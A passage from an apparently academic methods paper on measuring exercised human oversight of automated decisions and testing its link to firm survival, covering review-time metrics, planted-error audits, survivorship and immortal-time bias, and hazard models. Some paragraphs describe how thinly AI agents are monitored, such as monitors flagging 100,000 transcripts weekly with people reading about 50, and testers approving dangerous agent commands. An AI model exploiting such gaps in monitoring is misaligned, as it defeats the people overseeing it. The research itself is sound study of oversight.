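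The number of claims per doctor limits the possible review time, whatever the disputed average is. An internal spreadsheet that ProPublica saw listed 121,000 PXDX denials by one medical director in the first two months of 2022. Over 40 working days of eight hours each, this doctor could have spent at most about 9.5 seconds per claim, even with no other duties. That may be long enough to compare two codes with a list, which Cigna says is much of the job, but it is too short to read a medical record. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the spreadsheet.

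A survival study that relied on Cigna's policy would record that a doctor decides every denial and count Cigna as a surviving firm with heavy oversight. If the plaintiffs are right, Cigna's oversight of these claims was light, and the study would have put the company in the wrong group.

### Six candidate measures

Let $N$ be the number of decisions a machine makes or recommends in a year, and $R$ the number of those a person reviews, before or after they take effect. There are $H$ reviewers, who spend a total of $T$ minutes on review and overturn $O$ decisions. An investigator plants $P$ deliberate errors, and the reviewers catch $C$ of them.

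| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of decisions reviewed | $R/N$ |
| Minutes per review | $T/R$ |
| Decisions per reviewer | $R/H$ |
| Override rate | $O/R$ |
| Detection rate for inserted errors | $C/P$ |
| Authority to stop the system | No ratio: who can halt it without asking permission, and how many minutes a halt takes in a drill |

The share of decisions reviewed depends on what counts as a decision. Doctors review about 6% of Cigna's PXDX decisions if automatic payments count, but all of them if only denials count. The share also doesn't show how well the reviewed cases were chosen. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compiles what AI developers disclose about their internal agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks). At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000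 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. That is 0.05% of the flagged transcripts and, by the report's estimate, 0.0001% or less of all agent activity. If the monitors reliably pick out the worst cases, reading those 50 could be more useful than reading many thousands chosen at random, but people never see the cases the monitors miss.

Minutes per review can understate or overstate oversight, because a simple check may need only seconds and a long review may be a window that someone left open. An average also hides how the time is spread. A doctor who studied one claim in 50 for a full minute and signed the other 49 unread would average 1.2 seconds, the same as a doctor who glanced at all of them. The median is useful to record too, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes comparing it with the time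 available before the decision takes effect. When a firm keeps no timings, the number of decisions per reviewer, as in the Cigna calculation, gives an upper limit on the time per decision. But reviewers with few decisions may not use the time to check them, and one considered judgement can cover thousands of identical items, which raises the count.

Firms often keep override rates because their software logs them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing at all. That rule identifies the extreme case, but most firms will have a low rate rather than a rate of zero. Let $e$ be the share of the reviewed decisions that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong ones that reviewers overturn, and $f$ the share of correct ones that they overturn by mistake. Then

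$$\frac{O}{R} = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose two lenders have reviewers who never overturn a correct decision ($f=0$). At the first, the model is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 90% of its errors. At the second, the model is wrong 9% of the time and reviewers catch 10% of its errors. Both lenders have an override rate of 0.9%, but after review, 0.1% of decisions are still wrong at the first and 8.1% at the second.

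### Inserting errors on purpose

An investigator can tell these two lenders apart by adding some wrong decisions to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. The attentive reviewers would catch about 90% and the inattentive ones about 10%. If the inserted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, the investigator can also work out the model's own error rate by solving the equation above for $e$:

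$$e = \frac{O/R - f}{d - f}$$

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and, in its manual mode, asks the user's permission before it runs commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

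Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than they would when working with their own files. The article gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the low rate.

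An automated check isn't human oversight, but it may prevent more damage than the approval clicks it replaces. If firms that switch to such checks survive longer, the improvement would look like a benefit of less oversight unless the study measures the checks separately.

*EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI system for rating teaching videos, also measures false alarms. Experts reviewed the system's ratings with planted errors mixed in, and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 5% of a system's outputs were wrong, about four in five objections would be to correct outputs, so a high override rate would not show good oversight. Experts caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Because planting bigger errors can raise a firm's detection rate, a study needs to use errors of the same size at every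 firm.

The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% of cases where it was right. They often recognized an error but changed nothing. A measure of exercised oversight should therefore count a catch only if the reviewer's objection changes the final decision.

Some errors that reviewers miss are found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for samples of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, which defects were found afterwards, how severe they were and how long they went unnoticed. This method uses real errors instead of artificial, planted ones, but a firm that never looks for defects will appear to have none.

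Authority to stop the system matters most when the system itself is faulty and correcting its decisions one at a time would take too long. A job title is poor evidence of this authority, since a "head of AI oversight" may need a director's consent before switching off a profitable model. An unannounced drill is better but imperfect evidence, because an employee may readily halt a system in a drill but hesitate when a real halt would cost the firm a day's sales. A count of past halts is ambiguous in the same way as the override rate, since a firm with no halts may have a reliable system or employees who are afraid to stop it.

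### Records of human involvement

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that restricts a user's content or account must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must cover the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, the ways to contest it, and whether the platform used automated means. Platforms also send their statements to a public database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes two of its fields, one for whether software detected the content and another for whether software made the decision. With both fields, a researcher can tell whether a person removed a post that software had found or no person handled it.

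The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements about moderation decisions from 367 active platforms for one 180-day period, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The other 57%, about 2.2 billion decisions, involved a person in some way, but platforms don't have to report how long that person looked or whether they disagreed with the software. At one minute each, those decisions would take about 35,000 people working full time for the 180 days. Platforms must now also publish how many moderators they employ, in-house and through contractors, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Researchers can therefore estimate decisions per reviewer for each platform, but only roughly, because one moderator's decision may remove thousands of copies of the same post.

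The 43% figure is a poor guide to a typical platform. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* notes that a few marketplaces dominate the volume, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Platforms also differ greatly in what they submit, according to research cited in *Record Sufficiency*. Even with clean data for each platform, the database would cover too few platforms for a survival study. If 5% of the 367 platforms failed each year, there would be about 18 exits a year, but an equivalence test may need more than 300 exits in each group.

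Appeals are another source of data on overrides. Over two years, users filed 165 million appeals through the platforms' own procedures, and platforms reversed their decision in 30% of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. But people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the reversal rate for appeals is a poor guide to the error rate for all decisions. ProPublica's figures for prior authorization (approval before treatment) in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a separate process from PXDX, have the same problem. Patients appealed about one in five denials, and about 80% of those denials were overturned. If every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one right, then somewhere between 16% and 96% of all denials were wrong, because nobody tested the four in five that patients didn't appeal.

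Software developers leave detailed records of how they supervise AI agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A researcher who looked only at requests would therefore find much less oversight than one who looked only at plans. The 97% also excludes sessions without any requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

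In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Resilient Cyber reports. They seem to have replaced approval of each action with monitoring, the form of oversight that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to survive. An agent with more freedom may also go wrong more often, which would give them more to interrupt. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says its software stops for the user at least once in about 7% of chats in its automated review mode. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's, which count turns in which the user stopped the software.

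In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. An action such as deleting files may leave no trace in the finished code, so a firm with strict code review could still have weak oversight of what its agents do. The freedom developers gave agents varied far more from developer to developer than across one developer's activities, so a study should sample several reviewers in each firm instead of asking one manager. The answers are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones, so low-cost online surveys of oversight may collect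 many unusable responses.

None of these developer records identifies firms that later closed. Vendors could in principle match usage logs to company registers, but the logs would cover only one kind of work.

### What founders say they would delegate

A researcher can also ask managers how much work they are willing to hand over to AI. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning did this in *Delegating to AI: Beliefs and the Organization of Work at New Ventures*, a Harvard Business School working paper from June 2026. According to Antoine Buteau's summary, they surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups, which had 16 employees on average. The founders estimated how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person. They then estimated how likely they were to delegate the work to a person working with AI (74.2% on average), a person alone (42.2%) and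 AI alone (39.3%).

Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly assigned the founders to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. Founders who saw the optimistic version estimated AI's ability about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic one, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone was about 4 points higher. But founders with similar views of AI's ability differed widely in what they would delegate.

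Those differences matter for a test of survival because if firms chose their level of oversight only by the quality of their AI, a researcher could hardly separate the effect of oversight from the effect of the AI. A founder's taste for delegation is another source of variation, but it may be correlated with other traits that affect survival, such as appetite for risk. The survey also measures only stated willingness in one imagined task. A founder who prefers "a person working with AI" may end up with an employee who checks every reply or one who forwards them without reading them.

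### How random error shrinks an estimate

Every measure so far contains error, and even purely random error biases the result. Let $X$ be a firm's true exercised oversight and $W$ its measured score, with

$$W = X + U$$

where $U$ is random error, unrelated to $X$ and to whether the firm fails. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between firms:

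$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(U)}$$

Suppose the logarithm of the hazard is $\alpha + \beta X$, so that $\beta$ is the true log hazard ratio for one more unit of oversight. The researcher can't see $X$ and compares firms by $W$ instead. Some firms have high scores because their oversight is heavy, others because their error happened to be positive. The best straight-line prediction of $X$ from $W$ has a slope of

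$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,W)}{\operatorname{Var}(W)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(U)} = \lambda$$

because $U$ is unrelated to $X$. Two firms that differ by one unit in their scores therefore differ by only $\lambda$ units in true oversight, on average, and their log hazards differ by about

$$\beta_{\text{observed}} \approx \lambda\beta$$

For hazards this is an approximation, which works well when exits are rare and the effect is modest. Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation.

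If the measure of oversight has a reliability of 0.4, a true log hazard ratio of 0.22 appears as $0.4 \times 0.22 = 0.088$, which means a hazard ratio of 1.25 appears as about 1.09. Suppose the hazard ratio compares heavy with light oversight, and 1.25 is the smallest harm that matters. A large study might then report a 90% interval from 1.04 to 1.15 and conclude that oversight poses no important threat to survival, even though the true effect is at the threshold.

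Holding automation fixed makes the problem worse. If automation degree accounts for 20% of the variance in the oversight scores, comparing equally automated firms removes that much real variation and leaves all the error. The reliability of what remains is

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.25$$

and the log hazard ratio of 0.22 shrinks to about 0.055, provided that the researcher measures automation accurately.

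A researcher who knows $\lambda$ can divide the estimate by it. This widens the confidence interval by a factor of $1/\lambda$, which is 2.5 when reliability is 0.4, so a study with a poor measure needs to observe more failures.

### When failing firms overstate their oversight

A firm in trouble may exaggerate its human oversight to reassure a lender or a regulator. It may also have dismissed its reviewers to save money while leaving the oversight policy in place. The measurement error then depends on whether the firm is about to fail, so it no longer simply shrinks the estimated effect of oversight on survival toward zero.

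Suppose oversight protects firms, and that in one year 40 of 1,000 firms with heavy oversight fail, compared with 60 of 1,000 with light oversight. The hazard ratio of heavy to light is 0.67. Now suppose 20 of the 60 failing firms with light oversight had said in a survey that their oversight was heavy, and every other firm had answered truthfully. The researcher would see 60 failures among 1,020 firms in the heavy group (5.9%) and 40 among 980 in the light group (4.1%), a hazard ratio of 1.44. False answers from 1% of the firms would make oversight appear to raise the hazard by 44%, when it actually lowers it by a third.

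The random error described above pulls an estimate towards no effect. If failing firms exaggerate their oversight, this can reverse the estimate's direction, and a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Rating oversight after a collapse can create the opposite bias. Researchers who rely on lawsuits and news reports will find more evidence of neglect at failed firms than at equally careless survivors, so oversight will appear more protective than it is. Researchers can avoid both problems by scoring oversight from records that firms made well before any sign of trouble, such as software logs.

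### An index and an audit

A composite index should estimate how likely people are to catch and correct a machine's error. For application $k$ in firm $i$, it can take the form

$$E_{ik} = s_{ik} \times d_{ik} \times a_{ik}$$

where $s$ is the share of the machine's errors that reach a reviewer, $d$ is the share of those that the reviewer notices, and $a$ is the share of noticed errors that staff reverse in time to prevent most of the harm. The factors multiply because a failure at any stage lets the error through. If a firm reviews everything and acts on every objection but notices only 5% of errors, adding the three factors and dividing by three gives 68%, while multiplying them gives 5%.

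Brook and Calder are two of the imaginary lenders from the comparison of automation measures. Brook's staff look at every loan decision its software makes, but only for a few seconds, while Calder's staff carefully audit a random tenth of its software's decisions.

| | Brook | Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions made by software each year | 12,000 | 72,000 |
| Decisions reviewed afterwards | 12,000 | 7,200 |
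| Median time per review | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Errors that reach a reviewer ($s$) | 100% | 10% |
| Of those, errors noticed ($d$) | 5% | 60% |
| Of those, errors reversed in time ($a$) | 100% | 80% |
| Index ($E$) | 5.0% | 4.8% |

Brook reviews ten times as large a share of its decisions as Calder does, but Calder spends thirty times as long on each review. Their index scores are almost equal. If Calder's staff reviewed the riskiest tenth of decisions instead of a random tenth, and that tenth contained 40% of the errors, Calder's score would rise to about 19% with no extra work. An investigator can measure this benefit by planting errors among all of the software's decisions, before anyone chooses which to review, and counting how many are corrected. The investigator must intercept any left uncorrected before they reach a customer.

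The score for the whole firm is a weighted average over its applications,

$$E_i = \sum_k w_{ik}E_{ik}$$

where the weights add up to 1 and reflect the number of decisions or the money at stake. In line with Castellacci's advice to study individual applications, a researcher should keep the separate scores as well. Authority to stop the system is best kept as a separate variable, because it limits the damage from a fault in the whole system, and there is no obvious rate at which to trade that against correcting single errors.

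Few firms will let outsiders plant errors, so for most of a large sample a researcher would have to score oversight from logs of review times, overrides, workloads and the share of decisions reviewed. To calibrate this score, the researcher could audit perhaps 150 of 1,500 firms with planted errors and unannounced drills. In half of the audited firms, the researcher estimates how well each log measure predicts the audited index and weights the measures accordingly. The researcher then tests the log-based score on the other half. If the audit is accurate, the squared correlation between the score and the audited index in this second half estimates the score's reliability, $\lambda$. A reliability of 0.4 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63.

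The audit needs enough planted errors to be reliable. If firms correct half of them on average, with a standard deviation between firms of 25 percentage points, the audit's reliability is about 0.94 with 50 planted errors per firm and only about 0.77 with 10. The audit should take place before the exits under study, and the researcher should set the weights before looking at which firms failed.

A random subsample would also contain too few failing firms to show whether they exaggerate. With a yearly hazard of 5%, only seven or eight of 150 audited firms would fail in the following year. The researcher should therefore audit a larger share of firms with weak credit ratings, adjust for the oversampling in the analysis, and compare reported with audited oversight separately for firms that later fail and firms that survive. If the gap is wider among firms that fail, dividing by $\lambda$ won't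 correct the estimate.

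## Building a sample that keeps the organizations that failed

A study that leaves out failed firms can reach the wrong conclusion even if it measures automation and oversight perfectly. Suppose 100 lenders with light oversight and 100 with heavy oversight all start with the same sales. Over five years, 30 of the light group fail and the other 70 increase their sales by 50%. In the heavy group, 10 fail and the other 90 increase their sales by 20%. An investigator who could find only the surviving lenders would report growth of 50% with light oversight and 20% with heavy. But if the failed lenders' sales count as zero, total sales grew by 5% in the light group and 8% in the heavy group.

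Survivorship bias comes from studying only organizations that lasted long enough to be observed. To avoid it, researchers have to choose the organizations before anyone knows which will fail, then find out what happened to every one.

### Starting from a register

Governments keep registers of businesses for tax and statistics. The British register, which the Office for National Statistics uses to draw survey samples, lists businesses registered for value added tax or the payroll tax system. A researcher uses such a register to select all the firms in the chosen industry that were active on a particular date, or a random sample of them. This list is the cohort, and firms stay on it after they disappear from the register.

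The cohort's date should come before the technology spread. For generative AI, the end of 2021 would work, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A 2021 cohort leaves out firms founded later, including start-ups that relied on AI from their first day, so the researcher should add a cohort of newly registered firms each year. Some very small firms will still be missing. Eurostat (2024), the EU's statistical office, warns that national registers have different size thresholds, which especially affects data on start-ups.

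Each firm also needs an entry date, when its survival time starts. In the first cohort this is the date of the list, even for firms founded decades earlier. In later cohorts it is the date the firm registered.

The next step is to link each firm to records of its technology. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) did this for Denmark in *Who Adopts AI?*. The national statistics office drew firms from its business register for two surveys of AI use, and the researchers matched the answers to administrative records of each firm's accounts and workforce. The records were from 2022 and the surveys from 2023 and 2024, so AI was less likely to have already changed the characteristics they used to predict adoption.

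Some firms won't match any technology record, and the researcher should code their automation as unknown, not as zero. Failing firms may be harder to match, for instance because they have moved to a cheaper address. If the researcher counts all unmatched firms as non-users, automation will then appear to protect firms.

The researcher then follows every firm through the register's later annual files. ONS's *Business deaths* counts a business as dead if it was in the active file one year and absent from the next two. The U.S. Census Bureau links yearly snapshots of its register from 1976 onward by identification number, name and address. Its *About this Program* distinguishes an establishment, which is a fixed place of business, from a firm, which includes all the establishments under its control. This distinction keeps a bank that closes a branch from being counted as a bank that failed.

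Dormant businesses sometimes restart, so Eurostat's rules don't count a business as dead if it restarts within two years. Countries deliver final counts of deaths 30 months after the year ends. A study that includes exits from 2026 will therefore have to treat them as provisional until the middle of 2029.

### Recording how each one ended

A firm can disappear from a register for several reasons, and some businesses continue after their entry ends. The table gives a code for common cases.

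| What happens to the firm | What happens to its legal identifier | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The owner retires, pays all debts and closes | Ends | Closure |
| Creditors force it into liquidation and trading stops | Ends | Bankruptcy |
| A rival buys it while it is profitable | May end or continue under the new owner | Absorption, healthy |
| An administrator sells it to a rival after it becomes insolvent | Usually ends | Absorption, distressed, with the date of insolvency |
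| The owners move staff and contracts to a new company they have set up | Ends, and a new one begins | No exit |
| It stops trading for a year and restarts | May lapse temporarily | No exit |
| Nobody can establish what happened | Ends | Unknown |

Treating acquisitions as failures can reverse a result. Suppose that in one year, 4 of 200 highly automated lenders close and rivals buy 16 at a good price, while 12 of 200 less automated lenders close and rivals buy 4. If all exits count equally, the hazard ratio of high to low automation is 20/16, or 1.25. For closures alone, it is 4/12, or 0.33. Coding closures and acquisitions separately lets the researcher use statistical models that handle several types of exit.

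The official count of deaths has the opposite problem, because Eurostat leaves out firms that disappear through mergers, takeovers, break-ups or restructuring. A researcher who assumes that every firm without a recorded death is alive would count acquired firms as surviving indefinitely. The study needs a separate source on mergers to identify them.

When owners set up a new company specifically to take over a firm's staff and equipment, Eurostat counts the old firm as a survivor. Researchers can look for such cases by checking where employees go. If 45 of a vanished firm's 50 employees appear the next month on the payroll of one new company at the same address, the business has probably continued. Danish researchers can do this with registers that link employers to workers and go back to the early 1980s.

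Insolvency records help identify firms that failed financially, but they capture few of the firms that close. *Business Insolvency Demography 2015 to 2025* (Tuersley, 2026), an official publication, reports that 116 of every 10,000 businesses in England and Wales became insolvent in 2025. That is about an eighth of the rate at which UK businesses closed, although the two figures cover somewhat different populations. Some of the insolvent businesses also kept going, because a business counts as insolvent if any one of its companies does, and a buyer may take it over or an administrator may keep it running.

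Whether a study counts closures or insolvencies could determine its result. Of the UK businesses born in 2019, 38.4% survived to 2024, according to ONS, a loss of about 17% a year and well above the rate for all businesses. But Tuersley finds the lowest insolvency rate, 37 per 10,000, among businesses less than two years old, and the highest, 170, among those aged seven to ten. Young firms often close, but seldom through formal insolvency. If the most automated firms in an industry are mostly young, they will tend to seem more likely to fail in a study of closures and less likely to fail in a study of insolvencies, even if automation affects neither. The study therefore has to compare firms of similar age.

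Public agencies need a different outcome measure because a government can keep a failing agency open for decades or abolish a competent one after an election. Eurostat's data on business deaths also exclude public administration. For tax offices or benefit agencies, a researcher could record whether the government took away functions or budget, and how often courts overturned the agency's decisions. These are political and legal consequences, so they don't belong in the same hazard model as firm exits.

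### Firms that had to survive before they could adopt

Even a complete cohort gives a wrong answer if the researcher labels firms by what they did later. If a cohort starts with 1,000 firms and 10% of the remaining firms exit each year, whether or not they automate, 729 are left after three years. Half of these then adopt an automated system. Both halves continue to lose 10% a year, so about 266 firms remain in each after another three years.

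A researcher who looks back from the end of year 6 might divide the original 1,000 firms into "ever adopters" and the rest. About 364 firms adopted, and 266 of those survive, which is 73%. Of the other 636 firms, 266 survive, or 42%. Automation appears to help firms survive, although it has no effect. The 271 firms that exited in the first three years never had a chance to adopt, so they all count as non-adopters and lower that group's survival rate. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because no adopter could have exited during the years before it adopted.

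The hazards show where the error comes from. The numbers in the table are rounded after calculation.

| | Adopters | Non-adopters | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Ever adopter" applied from year 1** | | | |
| Firm-years | 2,081 | 2,604 | |
| Exits | 99 | 370 | |
| Yearly hazard | 4.7% | 14.2% | 0.33 |
| **Adopter only from the date of adoption** | | | |
| Firm-years | 988 | 3,698 | |
| Exits | 99 | 370 | |
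| Yearly hazard | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 |

Both calculations use the same exits. In the second, the researcher moves the adopters' first three years, about 1,093 firm-years, to the non-adopters' side because those firms had not yet adopted. This removes the false benefit. The researcher could also start the comparison at the end of year 3 with the 729 firms still in business, and group them by whether they have adopted by then. Three years later, 73% of the firms in each group survive.

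The same bias could produce false support for the claim about competition. In Hendrycks's scenario, only firms that last long enough to trust their AI drop their checks on it. If a researcher compares firms that "ever dropped oversight" with firms that never did, those that kept their checks will appear to fail more often, as the non-adopters did in this example. A study should count a firm as having heavy oversight until the day it drops its checks.

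A rule for detecting adoption can also introduce a little immortal time. Under the three-month rule that Kharazian and colleagues applied to Ramp's payment data, a firm that bought AI and closed six weeks later would count as a non-adopter. A survival study can avoid this immortal time by dating adoption from the end of the third month, when the firm first meets the rule, rather than from the first payment.

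Left truncation, a related error, arises when firms enter the data only after surviving for a while. Suppose 1,000 lenders opened at the start of 2016, again with a yearly hazard of 10%, and a survey of AI use first reaches them at the start of 2022. By then 531 remain, and 101 of those exit over the next two years. If the researcher counts survival from 2016, those 101 exits are spread over about 4,200 firm-years and the hazard appears to be 2.4%. Counting from 2022 gives about 1,010 firm-years and the correct hazard of 10%.

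Counting the years before an organization entered the data distorts the comparison most when the groups differ in age. An AI start-up may enter in its first year and an insurer with little automation in its hundredth. If the insurer's 99 earlier years count as time at risk, low automation will look very safe. Starting the count at entry removes this error, but it can't recover the firms that failed before the survey. If heavy oversight had already bankrupted the weakest lenders by 2022, a study that begins then would leave out those failures.

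### Samples that start with today's firms

Researchers who start with firms that exist now and look up their past will miss firms that failed, though this method is much quicker. A search of current websites for mentions of AI misses most failed firms because their sites usually go offline. A stock exchange's current list omits companies that went bankrupt or were taken private. An AI vendor's customer list omits firms that never adopted AI, and if it covers only current customers, it also omits those that failed or cancelled. Archived websites, old exchange lists and records of former customers can fill some of these gaps, provided that researchers still use the register to decide which firms belong in the study.

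Surveys that return to the same firms each year can lose failures too. *Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) uses a Spanish survey that covers about 1,900 manufacturers a year and added new firms between 1990 and 2016 to stay representative. The new firms help the survey describe Spanish manufacturing in each year, but they don't show what happened to the firms they replaced. One employment graph in the study also includes only firms present throughout, so it leaves out those that entered or exited.

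Baldwin and Sabourin (2004), in *The effect of changing technology use on plant performance*, use a 1998 Canadian survey whose sample Statistics Canada derived from its 1993 survey. The sample represents plants that continued operating over those five years, which suits their study of productivity and market share. They also report estimates corrected for this selection. A study of failure would also need the plants that closed between the two surveys.

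Researchers can test a sample for missing failures by comparing its exit rate with official figures. In the UK, 271,000 businesses died in 2025, or 9.4% of those active, according to ABC Money's *UK business births rise to 326,000 as deaths fall to 271,000* (2026). That rate is provisional, and statisticians have already revised the 2024 rate from 9.8% to 9.9%. Eurostat's *3.5 million new businesses opened in 2024 in the EU* (2026) gives 3.1 million deaths among 34 million enterprises in 2024, a rate of 9.2%. Preliminary national rates ranged from 3.9% in Greece to 29.2% in Estonia. Rates also vary by industry, from 6.7% in finance and insurance to 16.5% in transport and storage in the ONS bulletin for 2024.

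A random sample of 2,000 British finance and insurance businesses should therefore lose about 134 in a year. The number would rarely fall below about 110 by chance, so if a sample built from websites loses only 40, many failures are probably missing. The comparison must allow for size. About 69% of the UK businesses that died in 2024 had fewer than two employees, so a sample of larger firms could have a lower exit rate without missing any failures.

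Definitions of the death rate also have to match. The UK and EU rates divide deaths by all businesses active at any time in the year, including those born during it. The U.S. Census Bureau divides exits by the average number of establishments in the current and previous years. If an industry grows from 1,000 establishments to 1,100 while 100 of the original ones exit, the Census Bureau's method gives 9.5%, but the hazard for the original 1,000 is 10%.

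Researchers can also check the sample against a list of insolvencies from court or company records. If the sample is supposed to contain a tenth of the industry's firms, about 20 of 200 insolvent firms should be in it. Finding only two would suggest that the sampling method misses failing firms.

A register can also contain too many apparent failures. ONS reports that more businesses now register in large numbers at a single postcode, partly because of virtual offices and foreign internet sellers. In the West Midlands, such registrations helped reduce the five-year survival rate to 30.6%. Suppose real firms have a yearly hazard of 5% with or without AI, but 100 of the 1,000 non-adopters exist only on paper and disappear within the year. The non-adopters' hazard would be 14.5%, and the hazard ratio of adopters to non-adopters would be 0.34. Including only businesses that had at least a few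 employees when they entered the study should remove many of these paper businesses.

Official counts also show how long a study might take. About 1,035 British finance and insurance businesses with two or more employees closed in 2024. If 19% of such businesses answered a survey about oversight, the researcher would have oversight data for about 200 of that year's closures. The equivalence test described earlier needs about 688 closures across its two groups, so even a survey of the whole industry would take three to four years to collect enough.

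### Firms that don't answer

Response rates like that are realistic. In the Danish surveys, 23.1% of firms responded in 2023 and 18.9% in 2024, although the 1998 Canadian technology survey had a 98% response rate. A firm that stops answering may have closed, or its manager may be too busy trying to save it. The register shows whether it closed, but the researcher has no current information on its automation and oversight.

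One correction is to give more weight to the kinds of firm that seldom respond. If firm $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of responding, given its size, age, industry and other recorded characteristics, its inverse probability weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A firm with a 20% chance of responding counts as five firms, because it also represents four similar firms that didn't respond. Pulito and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the Danish registers. The firms that responded had 90 employees on average, compared with 36 in the population, and weighting reduced the average to 38. Weighting also reduced their average age from 24.0 years to 18.6, slightly below the population's 19.7.

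Weighting works only if firms with the same recorded characteristics were equally likely to respond whatever their oversight or prospects, and if every kind of firm had some chance of responding. For example, if 800 of 1,000 lenders have good credit and a yearly exit hazard of 5%, while the other 200 have weak credit and a hazard of 30%, then 100 lenders exit, or 10%. If half of the strong lenders answer the survey but only a fifth of the weak ones, the respondents are 400 strong lenders, of which 20 exit, and 40 weak lenders, of which 12 exit. The unweighted hazard is 32/440, or 7.3%. Weighting strong respondents by 2 and weak ones by 5 gives $(20 \times 2 + 12 \times 5)/1{,}000$, the correct 10%.

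Suppose the weak lenders closest to collapse are the least likely to respond, so that only 6 of the 40 weak respondents exit. The weighted hazard falls to 7%, and the credit ratings don't account for the drop. But the register lists the exits of all 1,000 lenders, so the researcher can see that the true hazard is 10% and the weights have failed. The researcher can then calculate separate response rates for lenders that later exited and lenders that survived, and use those rates to set the weights. This requires a weaker assumption, that among lenders with the same credit rating and the same outcome, responding had nothing to do with how they used or checked their AI.

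A selection equation tries to correct for characteristics that nobody recorded. Economists usually call this the Heckman correction, after James Heckman. It suits outcomes that only respondents report, such as sales growth in a follow-up survey. Let growth be $Y = \beta X + u$, where $X$ holds the firm's characteristics, including its earlier automation and oversight, and $u$ is everything else that affects growth. The firm answers the follow-up if $\gamma Z + v > 0$, where $Z$ holds the recorded influences on answering and $v$ the unrecorded ones. If $u$ and $v$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $v$ has standard deviation 1, average growth among firms that answer is

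$$E[Y \mid X, Z, \text{answers}] = \beta X + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(\gamma Z)}{\Phi(\gamma Z)}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The last term is the bias from looking only at firms that answer. The researcher estimates $\gamma$ from all the firms, including the silent ones, and then includes the fraction as an extra variable when estimating $\beta$.

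For this to be reliable, $Z$ should contain something that affects whether a firm answers but not how fast it grows. The Danish surveys combined online questionnaires with telephone interviews, and a researcher could choose at random which firms to telephone. Suppose that among firms still in business, 40% answer without a call and report average growth of 6%, while 70% answer when called and report 4.5%. Because the calls were random, the difference must come from the 30% who answer only when called, and their growth must average 2.5%, which suggests that reluctant firms grow more slowly.

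Another 30% never answer, and the survey has no direct evidence about them. Assuming normality, the selection equation gives them an average growth of about −0.8%, which makes the average for all firms 2.9%. If these firms grew as fast as the persuaded ones, the overall average would be 3.9%. The calls can't show which figure is right, so the researcher should report how much the estimate changes under different assumptions about these firms.

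## Estimating the risk of failure

After following a cohort for several years, a researcher can lay out the data with one row for each firm in each year. A lender that entered in 2022 and closed in 2025 has four rows, three marked "no exit" and the last marked "exit". A lender still trading when the study ends has only "no exit" rows. Statisticians call this lender censored because any exit would come after the study ends. Survival models use data from both kinds of firm to estimate how automation and oversight relate to the hazard.

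### Two ways to write the model

A discrete-time hazard model works with these yearly rows. If $h_{it}$ is the hazard of firm $i$ in year $t$, then

$$\ln[-\ln(1-h_{it})] = \alpha_t + \beta_A A_{i,t-1} + \beta_E E_{i,t-1} + \beta_{AE}\,A_{i,t-1}E_{i,t-1} + \gamma Z_{i,t-1}$$

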